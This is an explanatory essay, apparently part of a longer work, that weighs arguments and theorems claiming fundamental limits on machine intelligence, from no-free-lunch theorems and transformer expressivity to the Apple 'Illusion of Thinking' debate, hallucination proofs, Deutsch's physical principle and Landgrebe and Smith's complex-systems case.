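Suppose you know whether a shop was open on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and want to predict whether it will be open on Thursday. The four days have 16 possible patterns of open and closed. One forecaster predicts that Thursday will match most of the earlier days, and another always predicts the opposite.

Whatever happened from Monday to Wednesday, two patterns are still possible, one with the shop open on Thursday and one with it closed. Each forecaster is right in one of the two. There are eight possible histories for the first three days, so over all 16 patterns the sensible and perverse forecasters are each right eight times, as a forecaster using any other rule would be.

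The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this example. Every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen when its results are averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a version for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. They showed that no search method beats any other on the same kind of average.

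In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet cited the theorem in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, an essay arguing that an AI could not rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. Aaronson objected in a blog post, *Quickies*, that the theorem is trivial and concerns random instances of a problem. He called citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in the essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as that of Ray Kurzweil, a well-known optimist about AI.

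Aaronson doesn't spell out the objection, but it can be done by counting. A picture made of 10 × 10 black or white squares can have 2¹⁰⁰ different forms. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰ descriptions of under 80 binary digits, so whatever code you use, fewer than one picture in a million can be shortened by more than a fifth. The rest look like the static on an old television. Similarly, nearly all of "all possible problems" have no pattern to learn, and the theorem gives them the same weight as the few that do.

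The theorem, like Hume's problem of induction, counts against human learning exactly as much as against machine learning. People learn well because the world they live in has patterns that suit the way they learn.

The no-free-lunch theorems do show that a learner needs built-in assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias. A convolutional neural network, a design widely used for recognising images, applies the same small detectors at every point in a picture. This builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. The assumption would be useless on random squares, but it helps a great deal with photographs. A machine that learns to do what people do needs assumptions that fit human tasks, and the theorems don't imply that such assumptions are impossible or even rare.

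### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Even if a program with human-level ability could run quickly, it might be impossible to find one in any reasonable time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that it is impossible to do so by learning the program from examples of human behaviour. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, and even that everything the mind computes may be tractable. But they conclude that building a human-like mind is possible in principle but not feasible in practice, and that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

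Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can collect perfect examples, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The aim is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

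Here s is a situation described by up to n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might display in s. The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

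This is a very low bar. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, a program must beat chance by one in 10,000, so a success rate of 1.01% is enough. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. The problem is tractable if some method does this in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

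The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples that pair a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. You know that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which. This sounds easy, but data from a good cipher follow an exact rule and still look random to anyone without the key. The paper takes from earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara that the problem is intractable, in the sense of being NP-hard. The argument then goes like this:

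1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method M that solves the learning problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a "situation" and each single digit as a "behaviour", and give the examples to M.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have found something better than chance in one of the attempts. If none exists, no program that M produces can do noticeably better than chance. The test score therefore shows which is true.
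5. So M gives a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. But that problem is intractable, so there is no such method M.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but step 2 gives it examples from any source that a fast program can generate. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on ciphers, in which case step 4 would not follow. The argument shows only that no fast method learns from every such source. Computer scientists have accepted for decades that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn, and nobody building AI needs a method that learns them all.

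The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard in general but easy in some cases. If all the cities lie along one straight road, the shortest tour is to drive to one end, then to the other, and then home. To show that a particular kind of case is hard, you have to use something about that kind of case, but the proof uses nothing about human behaviour.

Guerzhoy also tests the argument on tasks that machines already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition, every step still works. The argument would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which machines have already learned to do. The same proof would even imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

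Another difficulty is that the theorem sets a low bar, since a system's behaviour need only be slightly more human-like than a random choice. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing systems fail to meet it except perhaps in trivially simple situations, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests may well reveal many differences between a chatbot and a person, but a chatbot replies sensibly to a page of text far more often than a program producing random letters would. Results for inputs of one size can't refute a theorem about how the required computation grows with input size, but they make it hard to believe that ordinary conversation is among the hard cases. Children also learn to talk and behave like other people in a few years, although evolution has given them a head start.

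A defender of the theorem could say that human behaviour includes the hard cases. People can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so some examples of what they do will look random to a learner. Guerzhoy replies that nobody could learn to predict a message encrypted with a secret key if the examples leave out the key, and that this failure isn't interesting. A machine with human-level ability has to be able to encrypt a message, but it doesn't have to guess somebody else's key. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the person's working or a program for the procedure.

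A direct reply from van Rooij and colleagues is hard to find. They require only that a fast procedure can generate the examples, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. Guerzhoy answers that it excludes very little, since fast procedures also generate ciphers and strings of nonsense that no person would write. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless repeated in a 2026 article for psychologists that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale.

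Even if someone repaired the proof, the theorem would apply only to an engineer working solely from examples of behaviour. Someone who also knew how the brain works would have more information, and so would face a different problem.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. He thinks a proof of their claim is conceivable, but it would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with learners whose built-in assumptions happen to suit that behaviour. Researchers may never find the right assumptions for a human-level learner, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

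## Do proven limits of one design carry over to all machines?

Even a correct and relevant theorem may cover less than people think. The best-known case in AI concerns the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks can and can't do. The proofs were sound, but many readers took them as a reason to give up on all neural networks.

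### One or the other, but not both

Electricians often connect a landing light to two switches, one upstairs and one downstairs, so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. A single-layer perceptron can't learn this rule.

Such a perceptron takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. It multiplies them by two weights, w₁ and w₂, and adds the results. If the sum is greater than a threshold t, it outputs 1 (light on), and otherwise 0 (light off). Training can change only w₁, w₂ and t. To follow the rule, these numbers must satisfy four inequalities:

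1. Both switches down, light off: 0 ≤ t
2. Only the first switch up, light on: w₁ > t
3. Only the second switch up, light on: w₂ > t
4. Both switches up, light off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last inequality, so no choice of weights works, however long the training.

Two layers can solve the problem. Unit A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one switch is up. Unit B outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are up. A final unit turns the light on if A − B > 0.5.

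| Switches (x₁, x₂) | A | B | A − B | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Minsky and Papert's main theorems deal with larger perceptrons, whose detectors each take input from only a few points of a picture. They proved, for example, that such a perceptron can't determine in general whether a drawing is all in one piece. They knew that more layers would add power, but nobody had a good way to train the inner ones. The trainer can compare the final output with the right answer, but has no list of right answers for units like A and B. Minsky and Papert guessed that work on networks with more layers would be sterile, though they also called for research to test that guess.

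The guess that other neural networks would share the perceptron's limits was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each inner weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Researchers still train neural networks this way. The theorems about perceptrons remain true, but they never applied to other networks.

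### What a transformer can do in one pass

Most of today's language models use a neural network called a transformer. It reads a text as a row of tokens, which are words or parts of words, passes them through a fixed number of layers, and produces the next token. A longer question gives each layer more work but doesn't add layers, so information still goes through only a fixed number of stages before the answer comes out.

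*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes earlier proofs that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such circuits can count and compare, but they probably can't follow a long series of steps that each depend on the one before.

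For example, imagine five numbered cups in a row and a list of a hundred instructions, each of which rearranges the cups. Anyone can find the final order by following the instructions one at a time, but that takes a hundred steps, and a transformer with 50 layers has only 50 stages. There might be a shortcut that needs fewer steps. Most experts believe that no shortcut works for lists of every length with a fixed number of layers, but this is an unproved conjecture, like P ≠ NP.

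### Writing out the steps

The limit applies only to a transformer that answers immediately. A language model can instead write a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate tokens that it reads back before answering. In the cups example, it can write down the new order after each instruction, so each pass through the network handles only one rearrangement.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much intermediate steps help a transformer when the input has n tokens. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of n, there is at most a small gain. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can carry out any procedure that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states, like the four rules that check whether the number of strokes in a row is even. If it may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve within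 the same kind of limit on its steps. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, using one token for each step. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for so many steps is probably impractical.

They also assumed an idealised transformer. In a real one, attention, the operation that draws information from earlier tokens, spreads over all of them, and the computer rounds its numbers coarsely. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved a similar result for transformers with both features. Their networks have to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the computation's length. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

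A model can also save space by periodically replacing its notes with a summary. In the same paper, small transformers learned to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search method. Those that summarized their notes reliably solved very hard puzzles, but models of the same size that didn't summarize failed once their notes grew too long. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that a transformer may be unable to learn a procedure even if some setting of its weights would carry it out.

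The limit on answering at once still holds. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that if you erase a transformer's chain of thought or replace it with filler, its accuracy can't exceed that of the best circuit with a fixed number of layers, however the transformer is trained. They tested the theorem on small transformers, using problems equivalent to the five cups in which each instruction amounts to an even number of swaps, so there are 60 possible final orders. With their chains, the transformers found the right order for lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the chains, the transformers did no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

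Larger models also depended on their chains of thought. Erasing these chains lowered the accuracy of openly available reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain.

Carlini lists this fixed depth among the limits that people believed language models could never overcome, and notes that chain of thought has already let models partly overcome it. The theorem is still correct, but it describes a machine that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and few people could do the cup puzzle that way either.

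### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Whether trained models make good use of their chains is a question for experiment. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported a failure that many people took for a new limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought, on four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway stop. You may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.
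- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line change sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, you rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a chain of thought, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. The ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions on small puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero.

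In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, though they had plenty of room to write more. Including the solution method in the question made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers" to reasoning that carries over to new problems.

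A reply appeared within days, most of it written by the language model Claude Opus. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but Apple's researchers had set such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen also argued that the models were running into limits on the length of their answers. The full list of moves for 13 disks would take some 82,000 tokens, at about ten tokens a move, and the models could write at most 64,000.

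Lawsen concedes that this doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks. He thinks the models decided to stop early, and cites one that broke off with a remark about not making the answer too long. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, their programs were usually correct, but he ran too few trials for a firm result.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but stood by their main finding. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before they could run out of space for the answer. Most models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

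An independent replication partly supports each side. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still had trouble at about eight disks. But it could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, so the earlier failures on large River Crossing puzzles came from setting puzzles that had no solution.

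Shojaee and colleagues object to Lawsen's test with a program. They argue that using software to find an answer doesn't show that a model can reason, just as a student who does an integral with software hasn't shown that she understands integration. This is a fair point about the language model on its own. But when the question is whether machines can do what people do, the machine includes its tools, since people also use paper and computers for long calculations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models still collapse on long chains of exact steps without tools, but do much better when they can write and run code.

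### Small errors and hard steps

Small errors can cause a collapse in accuracy that may look as if the model has suddenly stopped reasoning. Lawsen calculates that if a model gets 99.99% of tokens right and a single mistake ruins the answer, it will complete a 10,000-token answer correctly only about 37% of the time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula doesn't fit real models well. They suggest instead that slight errors in attention build up over a task, and that the model makes a mistake once the total passes a threshold. Their own formula depends on a noise level r and on the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, it reduces to

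accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, for example, the accuracy is 98% for a task of length 50, 63% for length 100, 22% for length 200 and 6% for length 400. On a graph this would look like a collapse, although the model works in exactly the same way throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on three models and eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 questions. It usually fitted well, but there were some systematic deviations and it failed completely in one case.

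If small errors cause the trouble, correcting them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided the Tower of Hanoi into single moves. Each call to a language model sees only the current position and proposes the next move. The system repeats the call until one proposal is k votes ahead of every other. If the right move comes up with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins the vote with probability

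1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that gets 99% of moves right makes a mistake about once every hundred moves on average. If a move must win by four votes, only about one chosen move in 100 million is wrong, which gives a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Meyerson and colleagues completed a task of over a million steps without an error, using fairly small models. But they had decided in advance what counts as a step, and they leave open how a machine could work out a good way to divide a task by itself.

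The same formula shows when voting fails. If the model gets a particular move right only 40% of the time, the right move wins by four votes only about one time in six, and even less often if a larger lead is required. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found moves like this in Checker Jumping. Most moves were easy, but each model consistently got a few wrong. Each call received only the current position, so later calls could not correct these mistakes.

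Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model look several moves ahead whenever the votes disagree. With this change, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs. Working through it one isolated move at a time never succeeded. The hard moves mostly differed from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from the puzzle itself.

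### Must language models state falsehoods?

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they state falsehoods fluently and with apparent confidence. Two groups have published theorems that seem to show this is unavoidable.

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use an argument similar to the proof about the halting problem. They take any list of language models that a procedure can generate, and number all possible questions. They then define a set of "true" answers so that the true answer to question 1 differs from the first model's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. A refinement of the argument makes each model wrong infinitely often.

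The proof is valid, but two of its assumptions limit what it shows. It defines a hallucination as any output other than the one true answer, so even "I don't know" counts as one. In the ordinary sense, a program that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The proof also chooses the true answers specifically so that the models get them wrong, so it doesn't show how often they will be wrong about the capital of France or the boiling point of water. If a computer could reproduce a person's answers, the theorem would apply to that person too.

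*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and two colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, considers more realistic errors. Its theorem is about a "base model", which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the probabilities the model gives to different texts are reliable. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

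The reason goes back to an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good developed. Suppose you record 100 birds in a wood, and 20 belong to species you saw only once. Then about 20% of the next birds you see will probably belong to species you haven't recorded. Similarly, you can estimate how many birthdays the training text leaves out from the number that appear in it only once. A base model that always produces a date has to guess the missing birthdays.

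But a machine doesn't have to produce a date. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. A machine with tools can similarly look up a fact that somebody has recorded, and abstain if nobody has.

Kalai and colleagues think that models keep guessing partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level given in advance. If t is 0.75, a mistake loses three points, so a model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only if p is greater than 0.75. This removes the reward for wild guesses, but the model still has to estimate p well. A machine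 that abstained from every difficult question would avoid falsehoods but could not do what people do.

### What a critic can still claim

Each of these designs had a limit that another design could get past, but that doesn't mean there will always be a way round. Stine made the mistake of assuming there would be for the speed of vehicles. Voting got language models past their small random errors, but it also exposed moves that a model consistently gets wrong. A critic can fairly say that the next design may have limits that nobody has noticed yet.

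A critic can also argue against one design without making a claim about all machines. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argues that current neural networks are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the computer game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it had trained on, whereas even a weak human player can cope with a new map. This is evidence about how AlphaStar learned, and Sublime could be right about neural networks even if another kind of machine eventually succeeds.

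Theorems about chain of thought show that a transformer that writes out its working can simulate any Turing machine, given enough size, memory and steps. So if some human ability is beyond every such transformer, it is beyond every other digital computer too, and proving that would take an argument of the kind Lucas and Penrose attempted. A critic who objects only to transformers has to argue instead that training will not find the right procedure, or that running it would take too many steps to be practical.

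## Does the human brain prove that thinking machines are possible?

No one has ever observed anything outrunning light, so a traveller who hopes to do it has no example to point to. People who hope to build a thinking machine do have an example, the human brain. Many of them think it proves that no fundamental limit stands in their way. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Human brains produce the full range of human cognitive abilities.
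2. A brain is a physical object, and everything in it obeys the laws of physics.
3. A machine can simulate any physical process, or match what it does in some other way.
4. So no fundamental limit prevents a machine from having these abilities.

Few people in this debate reject step 2. Biologists once seriously considered the idea that living things contain a special spirit that chemistry could never supply, but almost all scientists have given it up. Rapaport suspects that some arguments against AI rely on the same feeling about thought. A few well-known thinkers, including the philosopher Karl Popper and the brain scientist John Eccles, have held that the mind is distinct from the brain, and anyone who agrees with them can reject step 1. Most of the dispute is about step 3, which has a modest version and an ambitious one.

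### What a working example proves

The modest version of the argument requires very little physics. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, suggests that if the brain can think, it seems natural that a machine must be able to think too. Brains are lumps of matter that think, so the laws of physics allow some lumps of matter to think. If engineers could arrange matter in the same way, the result would also think.

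Birds once provided the same kind of evidence about flight. In Simon Newcomb's day, pigeons already showed that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible, so no fundamental limit ruled it out. But no pigeon could carry a passenger, and Newcomb could still doubt that anyone would build a machine that could. Engineers still had to make a light and powerful engine. Brains likewise don't show how long a thinking machine would take to build, or whether anyone will manage it. And because they are examples only of human ability, they don't show that a machine could be a thousand times cleverer than a person.

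The modest version also leaves open what kind of machine would be needed. If the brain relies on a non-computable process, as Penrose believes, engineers might have to build something other than a computer.

### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

The ambitious version is about computers. It relies on what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to this principle, a universal computing machine using finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system.

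*Simulation Quantization* (2014) explains two of these terms. A finitely realizable system is roughly one that somebody could build in a laboratory. A simulation is perfect if it gives the same outputs as the real system, with the same probabilities, for the same inputs. For example, a program perfectly simulates a fair die if each number comes up one time in six and the throws don't affect one another. The program doesn't have to predict what a particular die will show next.

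Despite the name, the principle is very different from the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what a person could calculate by following a definite method. A raindrop running down a window isn't following a method, so the thesis doesn't imply that a Turing machine could simulate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that people often misunderstand the thesis, particularly in recent work on the philosophy of mind.

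Deutsch argued that his principle was the physical assumption underlying the thesis. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* rejects this, but grants that the idea led Deutsch to define the universal quantum computer, which started a new field of physics. If this criticism is right, the evidence for the thesis doesn't support the principle, because mathematicians' agreement about what a person can calculate by rule is not evidence about physical systems such as raindrops or brains.

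Deutsch needed a quantum computer because an ordinary Turing machine can't simulate quantum systems perfectly in his strict sense. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) point out that a Turing machine can still work out what a quantum computer would do, but the time it needs grows exponentially. A full description of 10 quantum particles that each have two basic states can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, numbers. For 300 particles it can take about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a quantum computer may be much faster at some tasks, but it can't compute anything a Turing machine can't.

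If the principle is true and applies to brains, then some program could do what a brain does. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch concludes that artificial general intelligence "must be possible", given enough time and memory, but claims that the field had made "no progress whatever" in its sixty years. In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin say that such a machine is inevitable but very hard to build, and that progress in AI is not progress towards it. Deutsch thinks that AI researchers have been following the wrong approach, but he is certain that no fundamental limit blocks the right one.

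Deutsch has written that he proved the universality of computation in the 1980s "using the quantum theory of computation" (quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*). But according to Conscious Entities, he probably proved only that quantum computers are universal, in a sense of "computation" broader than Turing's. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call the principle a conjecture about physics.

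"Conjecture" is the right word because a proof from quantum theory can only show what follows from that theory, and physicists have no accepted theory that combines it with gravity. Penrose hopes to find his non-computable process in such a combined theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports that some theorists think processes beyond the reach of any Turing machine are physically possible. Nobody has demonstrated such a process in the brain or anywhere else.

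### Would a simulated brain understand anything?

A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, so perhaps a simulated brain wouldn't really think. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known objection of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself in a closed room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and get sensible answers back, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer is in the same position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. He thought understanding requires the "causal powers" of a brain, which come from its biology.

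Searle's objection is about understanding and consciousness, and it could be true even of a computer that does everything a person can do. He assumed that the answers from the room are as good as a Chinese speaker's. He also said that a model brain made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would only appear to think, so he again granted that it would behave correctly. He didn't deny that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines.

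Rapaport complains that Searle never explains what the causal powers are, except to say that they produce understanding. He also points out that some imitations are the real thing. For example, a program that writes music in the style of Bach does write music, even if the music is bad.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case

Landgrebe and Smith do claim that performance has a limit. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes, and a second edition followed in 2025. They agree that the brain is purely physical, but think it is a kind of physical system that mathematics can't adequately describe.

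They contrast such "complex systems" with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

- They evolve. Elements come and go, and the system's boundary can shift.
- They contain different kinds of elements, which interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in them at once.
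- They are non-ergodic, so averages can be a poor guide to what one system will do.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling down.
- Their relation to their surroundings keeps changing.
- They are chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later.

The weather and the stock market are examples, and Landgrebe and Smith say that a human being is another. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

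1. Computers carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To engineer human-level intelligence, you need a model that predicts the behaviour of the human brain and nervous system accurately enough for the purpose.
3. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
4. Nobody can obtain such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

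Landgrebe and Smith stress that this has nothing to do with computer speed, because a faster machine doesn't help someone who has no model to run on it.

### A gamble in which the average misleads

Their formal argument is about ergodicity. If you throw one die 6,000 times, the average will be close to 3.5, as it will if you throw 6,000 dice once each. Dice are ergodic because one long history gives the same average as many possible histories. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ.

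Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Suppose you start with £100 and toss a coin every round. Heads multiplies your money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so you seem to gain 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply your money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

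Both figures are correct. After two rounds there are four equally likely results: £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, which is 5% growth per round, but three of the four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the average over all possible players is about £13,150, while a player who has tossed 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52p. Only about 14% of players have more than they started with. A few enormous fortunes raise the average, so advice based on it would be terrible for most players.

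But this gamble is easy to model. Its rule takes one sentence to state, and a short program can simulate it. Someone watching a single player could discover the rule by writing down the factor by which the player's total changes each round, instead of the total itself. Landgrebe and Smith warn against inferring from such a simple example that real complex systems can be modelled too. That is reasonable, but the gamble still shows that being non-ergodic isn't enough to put a process beyond mathematics, so they need a further reason to think that brains are beyond it.

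### When the future differs from the training data

They look for that reason in how machines learn. A learning program adjusts itself to make its average error on n examples small:

average error = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)/n

Here ℓ₁ measures how wrong the program is on the first example, and so on. The user cares about the errors the program will make on future cases. The average error on past examples reliably predicts these only if the past examples and future cases come from the same source with the same probabilities.

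Suppose a program predicts how many loaves a bakery will sell each day. It learns from 300 days of sales, and on test days from the same period its predictions are off by four loaves on average. If a supermarket then opens next door, that average is still correct for the earlier period, but there is no guarantee that the program will be as accurate afterwards.

Landgrebe and Smith think that people and their surroundings are always changing, and that every conversation creates a context that did not exist before. They conclude that no set of examples can adequately sample what people do, so a machine in use will always meet situations that its training data didn't cover. People can respond suitably to a new situation without preparation, which is what Landgrebe and Smith mean by intelligence. In their second edition, they add that no training data could ever be available for the practical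 skills that people use without being conscious of them.

They are right that the guarantee is missing, but a program can do well without one. The baker has no guarantee either. She learnt from the same 300 days, and expects sales to fall because she also knows something about supermarkets. A program with information about supermarkets could also predict the fall.

Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. Almost any long paragraph a person types is a new sequence, and chatbots reply sensibly to many of them. Landgrebe and Smith may mean situations that are new in some deeper way, and they argue separately that benchmark scores overstate how well today's systems handle novelty. But then they have to explain how new a situation must be before no machine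 can handle it, and why people still could.

### Why they reject the argument from the brain

Defenders of machine intelligence sometimes support step 3 of the existence argument with a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like. A function is a fixed rule that gives one output for each input. If a person's behaviour follows such a rule, some network can imitate it.

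Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find this network. They also say that a bounded region is a poor picture of an open and changing world, and that there may be no fixed rule for human behaviour. This last point is weaker than it looks, because even if you answer "How are you?" differently on Monday and Tuesday, a fixed rule can produce both answers if its input includes everything that has happened to you since Monday.

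Their main answer to the argument from physics is that it doesn't help an engineer. To simulate a brain from the laws of quantum mechanics, an engineer would need its Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for its energy that determines how it changes over time. The simulation would also need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has any of this or knows how to measure it.

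That is true, but it limits what engineers can find rather than what computers can do. Landgrebe and Smith explicitly do not claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew its equations and starting state. So they allow that a suitable program may exist, just as every unwritten novel exists among the possible sequences of letters, but they deny that anybody can find it. This would be a fundamental limit only if no method of searching could succeed, and measuring every particle in a brain is just one method.

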